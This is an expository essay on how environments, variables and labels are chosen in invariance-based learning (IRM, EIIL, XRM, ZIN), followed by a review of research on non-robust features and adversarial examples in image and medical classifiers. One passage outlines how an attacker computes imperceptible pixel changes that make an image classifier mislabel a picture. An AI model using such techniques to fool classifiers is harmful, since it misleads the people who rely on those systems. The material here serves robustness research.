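In the theory behind IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues count any change to the system's equations as an environment if the causal graph still has no loops, the expected label given its causal parents stays the same, and the noise in the label stays within a finite range. The causal parents are then stable in every environment, because a change that would make them unstable does not count as one. This is acceptable in a theorem, but a researcher with data from two hospitals cannot check the condition without already knowing the parents.

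Nozick replies that scientists discover objective facts and admissible transformations together, using each to correct the other. For example, in Newtonian mechanics a rigid rod has the same length for every observer. Physicists later found that nature follows a different set of transformations, under which an observer moving past a one-metre rod at 60% of the speed of light measures it as 0.8 metres. They stopped treating length as objective and treated the space-time interval as objective instead.

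This is a good answer for physics, because people proposed the new transformations but did not decide whether the resulting predictions came true. It is weaker for machine learning, where researchers often have a fixed dataset and cannot run new experiments. Experiments also cannot settle the part of the choice that depends on purpose, such as whether a cow recognizer has to work on cartoons of cows.

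### One data set, two splits

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the same pooled data support opposite conclusions depending on how they are divided. In terms of Colored MNIST, suppose there are 20,000 images of digits, each red or green. The digit's class disagrees with the label in 25% of the images and the colour disagrees in 15%, and the two kinds of disagreement are independent. The table shows two ways to divide the images in half.

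| Label agrees with | All images | Split A, half 1 | Split A, half 2 | Split B, half 1 | Split B, half 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 12,750 | 6,750 | 6,000 | 6,800 | 5,950 |
| Digit only | 2,250 | 750 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| Colour only | 4,250 | 2,250 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 2,550 |
| Neither | 750 | 250 | 500 | 300 | 450 |
| Digit right | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Colour right | 85% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |

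In Split A the colour flips 10% of the time in one half and 20% in the other, so the digit is the stable feature. This is the original Colored MNIST. In Split B the label noise is 20% in one half and 30% in the other, so the colour is stable. IRM would learn to use the digit from Split A and the colour from Split B, although each pair of halves adds up to exactly the same images. (ICP would name no cause in either case, because both labels are equally common in every half and the empty set therefore passes.)

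Either split could plausibly arise. People may have labeled the digits, with some mistakes, before printers coloured each image to match its label. Two printers with different error rates would then produce Split A. Or people may have labeled coloured cards before artists drew a digit on each to match the label. Two artists with different error rates would then produce Split B. If a later printer gets the colour right only 10% of the time, a model trained on Split B will be right 10% of the time. The same will happen to a model trained on Split A if a later artist gets the digit right only 10% of the time.

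Lopez-Paz suggests that invariances can be partly ordered by the transformations they hold under, so that one is stronger than another if it holds under all the same transformations and more. This ordering can't rank the digit against the colour, because the digit stays the same when the printer changes and the colour stays the same when the artist changes, so someone has to know whether the printer or the artist will change.

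Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pooled distribution of inputs and labels from several environments, some other process with different invariant features produces the same distribution. More data of the same kind therefore cannot identify the invariant features without a division into environments, further assumptions or extra information.

### Why environments must not depend on the label

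Somebody with the pooled images could create Split B artificially by putting 53% of the images whose digit matches the label, and 40% of the others, into one half. The colour would then be stable however the data were actually generated. This works only because the person used the labels to divide the data.

Peters and colleagues let an analyst create environments by splitting observational data on a variable U only if U is neither the label nor a direct or indirect effect of it. Once all the parents of the label are known, a variable that is not an effect of the label gives no further information about it, so the relation between the parents and the label is the same for every value of U. A variable fixed before the label, such as distance to the nearest college in their study of pupils, meets this condition. U may be one of the predictors, though they expect the method to find more causes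 if it is not.

In the printer story, colour is an effect of the label, so splitting the images into red and green breaks the rule. Suppose red goes with label 1. Among images with a digit of class 1, 94% of the red ones have label 1, but only 35% of the green ones do. The digit's relation to the label looks very unstable, although the digit is the only cause of the label. Splitting on the label itself is even worse, because the expected label is then 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, whatever features the model uses. A hospital study of how ill patients were on arrival could easily make a similar mistake by treating intensive care and the ordinary wards as two environments, since illness sent some of the patients to intensive care.

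The rule requires much less knowledge than a full causal graph, and the order of events is often enough to apply it. It cannot show which of the two stories about the coloured digits is true, because they differ on whether the colour came before the label. An experiment could settle this by showing the original labelers some of the images again with the colours reversed. On average, their answers would stay the same if the printer story is true and follow the new colours if the card story is true. Nozick had this sort of investigation in mind, but it requires access to the people or the process that produced the labels.

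The analyst also chooses how finely to divide the data. Merging environments makes each test more powerful but can hide differences that would have identified a cause. Peters and colleagues suggest that the analyst could try several groupings and combine the results, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the extra tests.

### Finding environments automatically

Annotating environments is expensive, and annotators can record only differences that occur to them. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the environments from the data. Most of these methods train an ordinary model, assume that it has learned an unstable feature, and group the examples by how well it predicts their labels. An invariance method then treats the groups as environments.

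*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), by Elliot Creager, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Richard Zemel, proposes such a method, EIIL, which looks for a division that exposes differences in a reference classifier's predictions. In the pooled images above, a classifier that relied on colour would be right 85% of the time. The division that best exposes this reliance puts the 17,000 images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the remaining 3,000 in another. The digit agrees with the label in exactly 75% of each group, so an invariance method would select the digit, which is the correct feature in the printer story.

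In the card story the images are the same, so the division is also the same and the method again selects the digit, which is now the wrong choice. The division reflects whether the colour matches the label. In the printer story, that depends only on the printer's mistakes, which happen after the labeling and cannot affect it. In the card story, it depends on the labelers' mistakes, which are part of what produced the label.

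Lin and colleagues tested both cases with neural networks. EIIL's test accuracy was 67.2% when the digit was the stable feature and 17.8% when the colour was. Ordinary training reached 14.5% and 80.1%, and IRM, which received the true environments, reached 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL's developers found that its success depends on what the reference classifier has learned, and left open how to choose one in general.

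Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, add that earlier methods of this kind often still need human annotations. The first model has to rely on the shortcut alone, but if it trains for too long, it memorizes the exceptions and the division no longer isolates them. Researchers usually decided when to stop by checking a validation set with human-annotated environments. In the results Pezeshki and colleagues collected for one such method, just train twice, worst-group accuracy averaged 76.2% over four datasets with those annotations and 58.9% without them.

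Their own method, XRM, avoids this:

1. Train two networks, each on a random half of the data, so that every example is new to one of them.
2. When a network confidently misclassifies an example it has not trained on, sometimes change that example's training label to the wrong answer. With two classes, the probability of a change is 2p − 1, where p is the network's confidence, so it is 0 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.8 at 0.9. This pushes both networks further toward the shortcut.
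3. Among several runs with different settings, keep the one with the most changed labels at the end.
4. Put every example that at least one network gets wrong, judged by its original label, in one environment and the rest in the other.

Pezeshki and colleagues then trained classifiers with GroupDRO, a method that minimizes the error on the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and environment. On four commonly used datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 80.4% with the XRM environments, 80.6% with human ones and 67.3% with no environments. On Colored MNIST it was 69.7% with XRM and 10.1% with the human environments. Colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time in both human environments, so minimizing worst-group error does little to discourage its use, whereas XRM puts the images with misleading colours in a separate group. XRM also divided the photographs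 of planes and deer in CIFAR-10, which has no recorded environments. The easy cases were planes in blue skies and deer on green land.

The results are less even with other training methods. With one that balances the groups by discarding examples, worst-group accuracy on a dataset of online comments was 44.6% with the XRM environments and 71.1% with the human-annotated ones. The scores also depend on human judgement, because all these worst-group accuracies are measured on groups that people annotated.

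Pezeshki and colleagues also looked for conditions under which XRM fails. They made four versions of Colored MNIST and trained GroupDRO on the XRM environments. The first two rows in the table are indistinguishable from each other in the pooled training data, and so are the last two.

| Stable feature | Digit right in training | Colour right in training | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, XRM environments | Best stable rule |
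|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Digit | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM does well when the stable feature is the harder one to learn. It is reasonable to assume this for recognising cows, because a green field is easier to detect than an animal's shape, but not for sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, where the easy feature, colour, is the right one. Whoever chooses XRM for a task has therefore already judged that the model should rely on the harder feature.

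### Extra information

Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which people supply a recorded variable, such as the date or place of a photograph, and their method, ZIN, learns to divide the examples into environments from that variable alone. ZIN is trained to find the division that makes the current model's features appear as unstable as possible, while the model is trained to keep its features stable.

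They prove that, under some technical assumptions, this method identifies the stable features if the extra variable meets two conditions, and that it can fail if either is violated. First, the variable must add no information about the label once the stable features are known. Second, for every unstable feature, at least one division of the data based on the variable must reveal that the feature is unstable. The first condition rules out using a direct cause or effect of the label as the extra variable, much as the rule of Peters and colleagues rules out effects. Checking this condition directly would require knowing the stable features, which the method is supposed to find, so in practice somebody has to argue for it from knowledge of the subject.

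In one experiment, ZIN's accuracy depended on the choice of extra variable. The task was to classify land cover from satellite data, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN's accuracy in Africa was 66.1% with latitude and longitude and 62.5% with climate variables, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate variables to the climate's own relation to land cover. EIIL reached 64.8% without any extra information.

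In another experiment, the task was to tell whether a face was smiling, and smiling was correlated with gender in the training photographs. ZIN did not receive the gender annotations. With one other annotated attribute, its accuracy on the worst test set was 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. With seven, it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM using gender as the environment. People chose the seven attributes, which included eyeglasses, youth and high cheekbones. The choice is open to question because a smile can make cheekbones look higher, so the cheekbone annotation may be an effect of the label.

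### Contexts proposed by a language model

In Lopez-Paz's procedure for language models, a model answers a question from several perspectives and keeps what the answers share. These perspectives are the environments, and they also have to be chosen. He writes that people now mostly make this choice when they curate, augment or synthesize training data. In his sketch, the model proposes the perspectives, and its answers can suggest further ones. He describes this as the model carrying out Nozick's joint discovery of facts and transformations.

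The comparison is only partly convincing. In Nozick's account, new observations can overturn the current list of transformations. A model that answers its own questions makes no new observations, so it cannot catch errors shared by its whole training corpus. Lopez-Paz also warns against using too many perspectives, because the answers may then have too little in common to be informative.

The impossibility result of Lin and colleagues does not apply directly to language models, which see more than pairs of inputs and labels. Lopez-Paz quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had held that causal questions cannot be answered from observational data alone, but reconsidered when he realised that training text may itself contain causal information. A model that has read how Colored MNIST was made could know that the colour came after the label, but that knowledge would still come from the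 people who wrote it down.

Lopez-Paz suggests that a model which keeps learning after release could treat unrelated groups of users as environments and learn only what holds across them. He warns against using successive periods of time as environments, because the model would then discard new facts as unstable, even useful ones such as the name of the current prime minister.

### Variables

The choice of variables can matter as much as the choice of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that some scientific discoveries came from finding the variables in which different phenomena, such as falling apples and orbiting planets, obey the same law. An apple near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, while the moon accelerates toward the earth at about 0.0027. But the moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as the apple is, and acceleration multiplied by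 the square of this distance is the same for both.

The same freedom can make a bad feature look good. Suppose 90% of cow pictures and 10% of camel pictures in one country have a green background, because the pastures there are green. In a drier country the pastures are yellow, and the same percentages have a yellow background. The feature "green background" is unstable, since it points to cows in the first country and hardly ever occurs in the second. The feature "background in the colour of the local pasture" is stable across both. An analyst who lists the first feature as a candidate will discard the background, while one who lists the second will keep it and fail on pictures taken at a beach. Newton's variable, by contrast, could be tested on planets and moons that played no part in its choice.

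Whether a variable is a causal parent depends on which other variables are recorded. The dose of a drug may be a parent of the patient's recovery in a table that omits the drug's concentration in the blood, but may no longer be one once the concentration is added. The choice of variables affects the result of the invariance test, because in a population that absorbs the drug less well, the relation between dose and recovery changes while the relation between concentration and recovery may not.

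Lopez-Paz points to a passage in which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen equates deciding which features of a problem are relevant with deciding which transformations leave it essentially the same. Someone could therefore start with the variables instead of the environments, but the decision would be no easier. Wigner thought that "relevant" was ill-defined here too.

### Labels

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students, Eric and Irma, who disagree about what a label is. Irma reports Bernhard Schölkopf's view that recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal prediction, because the writer first had a digit in mind and the pixels are its effect. Eric replies that most supervised learning predicts human annotations. A person looks at the pixels and writes down a label, so the pixels cause the label.

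The label of a handwritten digit can be a cause or an effect of the image, depending on what the label records. Suppose somebody means to write a 7 but writes something that looks like a 1. If the label records what the writer meant, it is 7 and the image is its effect. If it records what a reader sees, it is 1 and the image is its cause.

If labels are annotations, then the features that cause them are whatever influences the annotators. Suppose annotators tend to call a blurred brown animal a cow when it is in a field and a camel when it is on sand. The background is then a cause of the label, and by the invariance standard it is a good feature for as long as annotators behave this way. A researcher could detect this influence by showing annotators the same animals on different backgrounds. But the researcher would do this only because they already believed that the background shouldn't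 count, and that belief is a human judgement about the task.

Eric argues that if annotators nearly always agree and label the same way everywhere, the expected label given the image is the same in every environment. Irma concludes that ordinary training then has a good chance of success. Eric adds that it can still fail when there are too few examples, when the model is too simple or when new images look very different from the training images. But if annotators in one country count a water buffalo as a cow and those in another do not, the equation for the label differs between environments, and methods such as ICP lose their guarantees.

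Labels that record measured outcomes are different. In Irma's example, an X-ray is labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. The tumour causes both the shadow on the X-ray and the biopsy result, so the model is predicting a cause from its effect. Suppose the shadow appears in 90% of patients with a tumour and 10% of those without one. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have tumours, a patient with the shadow has a 90% chance of having a tumour. In a screening programme where 1% have tumours, the chance is about 8%. Because this chance differs between the two settings, the shadow fails the invariance test even though it is a real sign of disease.

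Suppose the label comes not from the biopsy but from a radiologist who looks only at the X-ray and writes "suspicious" whenever the shadow is there. The expected label given the shadow is then the same in the clinic and in the screening programme, so the shadow passes the test on the same X-rays. Irma expects invariance methods to be most useful for anticausal problems, since the relation between input and label is more likely to change there. But with the biopsy label, the method would discard the shadow, while a doctor would keep it and adjust for how common tumours are, because how often the shadow appears in patients with a tumour and in patients without one stays the same.

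Measured outcomes depend less on annotators' habits, but people still choose which outcome to use. A hospital could train a model to predict the biopsy result, the need for surgery or survival after five years, and different features may be stable for each. Doctors also decide which patients have a biopsy, partly from the X-ray, so a dataset of biopsy results leaves out patients whose X-rays did not worry their doctors.

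The dialogue also suggests treating groups of people as environments, so that the best way to treat individuals with similar relevant features is the same in every group. This would not correct biased labels. Suppose employers hired 60% of men and 30% of women with the same qualifications, and a researcher treated men and women as two environments. The qualifications would fail the invariance test because the expected label given the qualifications differs between the groups. A representation combining qualifications with gender would pass automatically because the two environments would share no feature values.

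## Features that predict well but that people cannot perceive

The disputed features so far, such as green pastures and chest tubes, are things that people can see. Neural networks also use patterns in images that people cannot see. People have little reason to favour such a pattern on their own judgement, but it meets the invariance standard as long as its relation to the label is stable across environments.

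### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, a network that had correctly labeled a photograph of a panda called it a gibbon after a change that people could not see. An attacker with access to the network picks a wrong class, calculates which way to change each pixel to raise the network's score for that class, changes all the pixels by a tiny amount, and repeats. A common limit on the total change to any pixel is 4/255, or four steps on the scale of 256 brightness levels that most image files use.

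Such small changes can matter because a network can add up weak evidence from thousands of pixels. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. In one class, half of the values are on average 0.01 higher than usual and the other half 0.01 lower, and in the other class the pattern is reversed. Each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, twenty times the shift, so nobody would notice the pattern. But a rule that adds up the first half of the values and subtracts the other half is right 99.7% of the time, because the random variations mostly cancel. An attacker who moves every value by 4/255, or about 0.016, against the pattern reduces this to 6%.

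Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give definitions that fit this case. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f be a feature scaled to have an average of zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

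Δ is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. A non-robust feature is a useful feature that is not robust. The brightness pattern is non-robust because the attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

The formula has no term for human perception, but people choose Δ, usually to contain only changes they would not notice. If attacked pictures count as an environment, the brightness pattern also fails the invariance test; otherwise it may pass. Robustness is therefore a kind of invariance to transformations that someone has chosen in advance.

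### Learning from pictures that look mislabeled

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether the changes that fool a network are meaningless quirks of that network or contain information about the classes. Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on correctly labeled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, pick a target class and alter the picture imperceptibly until the network assigns it to that class.
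3. Replace the photograph's label with the target class. A picture that people see as a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these altered pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, the target class was random, so the visible content of a picture gave the new network almost no information about its label. In the other, the target class followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog "cat", so the visible content reliably pointed to the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and from a simplified version of ImageNet.

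| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random version, the new network classified most of the ordinary photographs correctly, although none of its training pictures had a label that a person would call correct. Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

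The rule-based version produces lower accuracy but is arguably better evidence. In the random version, an alteration might make a dog look slightly more like a cat, and the new network could learn from that. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that this kind of leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy. With a fixed rule, a network that relied on visible content would label dogs in the test set as cats, so leakage is unlikely to explain the 43.7% accuracy.

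Another objection is that the new network simply copied the first one, which had learned from correct labels. In a sense it did, but it could do so only through the imperceptible changes, so what it copied must have been mostly non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that these features are real patterns in the data. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and it does not favor ears or a tail over other equally predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial vulnerability as a mismatch between the geometry of the data and a "human-specified" notion of robustness. On this view, the network is not wrong about the distribution it learned from, and people who want it to ignore these patterns must build that preference into the training.

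In a complementary experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced networks with some resistance, which suggested that the weakness comes from the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They confirmed that networks can learn from the relabeled pictures, but networks trained on the rebuilt pictures reached only 2.0% accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for networks trained directly on attacked pictures. Removing non-robust features from the data this way does not remove most of the weakness.

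### Stability across learners

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness with only one kind of learning, supervised classification. A network can learn to classify by a meaningless pattern that somebody has planted in the pictures, so success at classification alone doesn't show that a feature is informative. Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it works across four learning paradigms:

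- Supervised learning predicts labels.
- Contrastive learning gives two altered versions of the same picture similar representations.
- Masked image modelling fills in hidden patches of a picture.
- Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from pictures.

The last three of these four kinds of learner need no labels. To compare them, Li and colleagues made sets of pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, taken from supervised networks as in the 2019 work. They trained each kind of learner on each set, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to its internal representation. The probe's accuracy on ordinary test pictures measures how much usable information about the classes the representation contains. They divided that accuracy by the accuracy the same kind of learner reaches when trained on ordinary pictures, and scored each feature set by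 the lowest of its four ratios.

| Test | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from the supervised results of Ilyas and colleagues | 0.854 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of four paradigms | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised learning | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion model | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, worst of four paradigms | 0.672 | 0.134 |

Robust and non-robust features are almost equally useful for supervised learning on CIFAR-10, but non-robust features lose most of their usefulness under other learning paradigms. Similarly, adversarial examples made for one supervised network usually fool supervised networks with other architectures but rarely fool a contrastive network, even one with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a paradigm.

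This criterion has the same form as the invariance standard, but it uses the worst result over a set of learners, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues use the largest error over a set of environments. A feature can meet one standard and fail the other. All four learners could probably pick up green pastures from photographs of cows, because pastures fill much of the picture, but relying on pastures would still cause errors on photographs of cows at the beach. The brightness pattern identifies the class almost perfectly and could have the same relation to the label in every hospital or country, but a learner that reconstructs pictures might ignore it. The pattern accounts for only about 0.25% of the variation in each pixel, so modelling it would hardly improve the reconstruction.

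Stability across learners is therefore a different standard from causal invariance, and not a better one for predicting in new environments. A feature may score low simply because it is faint. Li and colleagues also motivate their standard partly by human judgement, since they give the features people use as an example of truly useful ones. Their test is better suited to the separate question of whether a pattern comes from the data or from the learner.

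Crawford and colleagues address a narrower version of that question. They call an adversarial example a bug if it exploits a blind spot of one trained network without changing any feature that predicts the label in the data. They train four more copies of the network from different random starting points and measure how much the altered picture changes the copies' average output. They classify the example as a bug if the copies barely respond. If the copies respond as they would to a real change of class, the attacker has probably changed a feature of the data.

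The two kinds also respond differently to flipping, cropping, slightly rotating or recolouring the altered pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Those made not to transfer to the copies kept it only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the attacked network returned to the right answer. Weak attacks produced many bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. Their copies share an architecture and a training method, so agreement among them cannot show whether a different kind of learner would find the same feature.

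### Artefacts and genuine regularities

A pattern that several networks find can still come from the way they process pictures. Scientists call such patterns artefacts. Unlike random noise, artefacts are systematic and reproducible, but they arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, and someone who doesn't know about the Doppler effect would wrongly conclude that the horn itself had changed pitch. Weather forecasters who understand the effect can use it to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

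A mathematical example is closer to neural networks. When smooth waves are added together to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots next to the jump by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but does not remove it. The overshoot is a reliable sign of where the jump is but a misleading sign of how high the signal is, so it is useful for timing heartbeats but dangerous for setting a pacemaker's voltage.

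Non-robust features could be artefacts of this kind, or they could be genuine regularities that people cannot perceive. Many birds have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so they see real contrasts in plumage that people cannot. Networks may have a similar advantage in problems such as predicting how proteins fold, where many weak interactions along the chain matter at once.

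The invariance standard is poorly suited to separating these possibilities. If the same network processes the pictures from every hospital, an artefact of the network will appear at every hospital and may predict the label equally well at each. The artefact is then much like X2 in the running example, which helps prediction as long as the instrument that produces it works the same way.

Several other kinds of evidence would help:

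- Researchers can vary the architecture and the training settings and record when the feature appears. Image generators used to produce faint checkerboard patterns, which researchers traced to one step in how the networks enlarge pictures and could then reduce.
- They can study the same data with very different methods, as sociologists do when no single survey method is trustworthy. A pattern that turns up in all of them is less likely to be an artefact, although a failure to turn up in one may only mean that the method is insensitive.
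- They can look for an explanation of how the feature arises, which would also indicate when it will stop working.
- They can check whether the feature is a mixture of a visible feature and useless noise. A classifier would lose nothing by using the visible part alone. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits such mixtures, but argue that networks could not have learned from the relabeled pictures if these were all there was.

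Whether a pattern is an error may also depend on how it is used, as the overshoot shows. If so, the label "artefact" partly reflects a human purpose and is not a standard independent of it.

Nelson Goodman posed an older philosophical problem behind this when he defined "grue" to mean green before some future time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past evidence supports both descriptions equally. W. V. Quine suggested that people trust "green" because evolution shaped them to notice features that helped their ancestors survive. Evolution did not shape people to notice non-robust features in this way. But Quine also expected mature science to replace people's inherited sense of similarity with whatever features lead to successful predictions, which could include features that no person can perceive.

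### Variables that different observers would share

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) addresses the related question of when one observer can be sure that another observer's concepts translate into its own. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain how observations are related. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions on a latent for translation to be guaranteed. Roughly, the latent must account for all the dependence between different parts of the world, and observers must be able to work it out from the separate parts.

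If someone tosses the same biased coin in two batches of a thousand, either batch alone reveals the bias to within a few percentage points. Once an observer knows the bias, one batch gives no further information about the other. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent. The exact sequence of heads and tails in one batch is not a natural latent, because the other batch does not reveal it.

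The conditions do not require a feature to be perceptible to people. In the brightness example, the 3,072 pixel values can be split into two halves, each with its share of the pattern. Given the class, the halves are independent, and either half alone identifies the class 97.5% of the time. The class is therefore roughly a natural latent between the halves, even though a person sees only noise in the picture. An observer who models both halves accurately would have reason to track the class, but people do not model them that accurately.

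### Tests under distribution shift

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabeling experiment on five sets of medical images. The networks trained only on non-robust features did well on test images of the same kind. Their balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the classes, was 59.24% on a set of tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on a set of chest X-rays labeled for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

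Mouton and colleagues then tested the networks on blurred, noisy, compressed and otherwise degraded versions of the test pictures. For comparison, they trained one network normally, which could use every feature, and one on attacked pictures, which had to rely mainly on robust features.

| Balanced accuracy | Every feature | Mainly robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, original | 88.55% | 76.08% |
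| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, original | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Non-robust features improved accuracy on familiar pictures and reduced it on degraded ones. Networks that had only non-robust features fell to slightly above chance on degraded pictures in four of the five sets, but still performed strongly on those in the pneumonia set.

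These tests are harsh on non-robust features because blurring and compression remove the fine detail that probably carries many of them. Two hospitals with similar scanners might preserve that detail. However, the pneumonia result may look better than it is. The degraded pictures are altered copies of the original test pictures, so they could retain a scanner's signature or some other trace of their source. Zech and colleagues showed that a network can easily identify the hospital an X-ray came from. Mouton and colleagues say that a test on independently collected data would be informative.

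Some indirect evidence comes from a natural shift. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings that each focus on a particular bird and tested them on soundscapes, which unattended recorders collect in the field and which often contain several species at once. Adversarial training, which uses attacked recordings, improved the average precision score on unaltered soundscapes by up to 10.5% relative to ordinary training. This is what one would expect if some non-robust features fail in the field. However, adversarial training also acts as strong data augmentation, and the comparison does not isolate the features that caused the gain.

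Imperceptible patterns may mislead networks even without a distribution shift. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the standard network was right on 5,002 photographs, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140. When Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from those 2,140, the standard network got 31.8% of them right. They infer that non-robust patterns had misled it. However, any two networks will disagree on some photographs, so not all 2,140 are evidence of this.

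On these figures, the standard network's net advantage is 5.7 percentage points, so its extra features help more often than they hurt. The photographs on which they hurt differ greatly between networks. When two networks had different architectures, usually less than 15% of the photographs in their combined groups were in both. Even cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 photographs out of the group and 873 new ones in. This suggests that the problem comes partly from how each network processes pictures, not only from the photographs.

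The most direct test would be to repeat the relabeling experiment with X-rays from one group of hospitals and test the new network on unaltered X-rays from another, but none of these studies does this. High accuracy would show that the non-robust features still predict well in the second group, while accuracy near chance would show that they do not. Repeating the test with different training and test hospitals, and with different kinds of learner, would also help to separate features of the disease from features produced by the equipment.

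### Four kinds of feature

Two questions sort the features in this debate: whether people can perceive a feature, and whether its relation to the label is stable.

| People can perceive it | Stable | Example | Invariance standard | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The light source's colour levels, as predictors of a sensor's reading in the light tunnel of Gamella and colleagues | Accept | Accept |
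| Yes | No | A green pasture, as a sign of a cow | Reject | Reject |
| No | Yes, under artificial degradation | The non-robust features of pneumonia X-rays tested by Mouton and colleagues | Accept provisionally | Reject or withhold judgement |
| No | No | The non-robust features of tissue slides in the same study | Reject | Reject |

The example in the third row is the least secure of the four because the shift was synthetic. It is also where the standards most clearly conflict. If the relation held in other hospitals, the invariance standard would give no reason to discard the features. Someone who accepts only reasons a person could use would still discard them and lose accuracy. On the medical datasets, discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on familiar pictures by 2 to 12 percentage points.

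A patient who wants the most accurate diagnosis may approve of a feature that no doctor can see, just as people rely on blood tests for substances they cannot see. But a doctor can usually find out what a blood test measures and what makes it fail. Nobody yet knows this about non-robust features, and a doctor cannot check a prediction based on them by looking at the X-ray. Ilyas and colleagues warn that as long as a model relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. Mouton and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would prefer the more accurate model or the more interpretable one.

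The first two rows do not show some disagreements, because people can perceive a feature without approving of its use. For example, people refuse to use gender in hiring even where it is stable, and doctors keep using the shadow of a tumour on an X-ray even where it fails the invariance test.

Whether a feature belongs in the third row also depends on whether anyone might tamper with the images. When Mouton and colleagues attacked their networks, the accuracy of those trained only on non-robust features fell to essentially zero on all five datasets, including pneumonia, while the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks stayed between 57% and 74%. A hospital that controls its own image files might reasonably leave attacks off its list of environments, but an insurer that accepts X-rays from claimants should include them, so for that insurer the pneumonia features belong in the fourth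 row.
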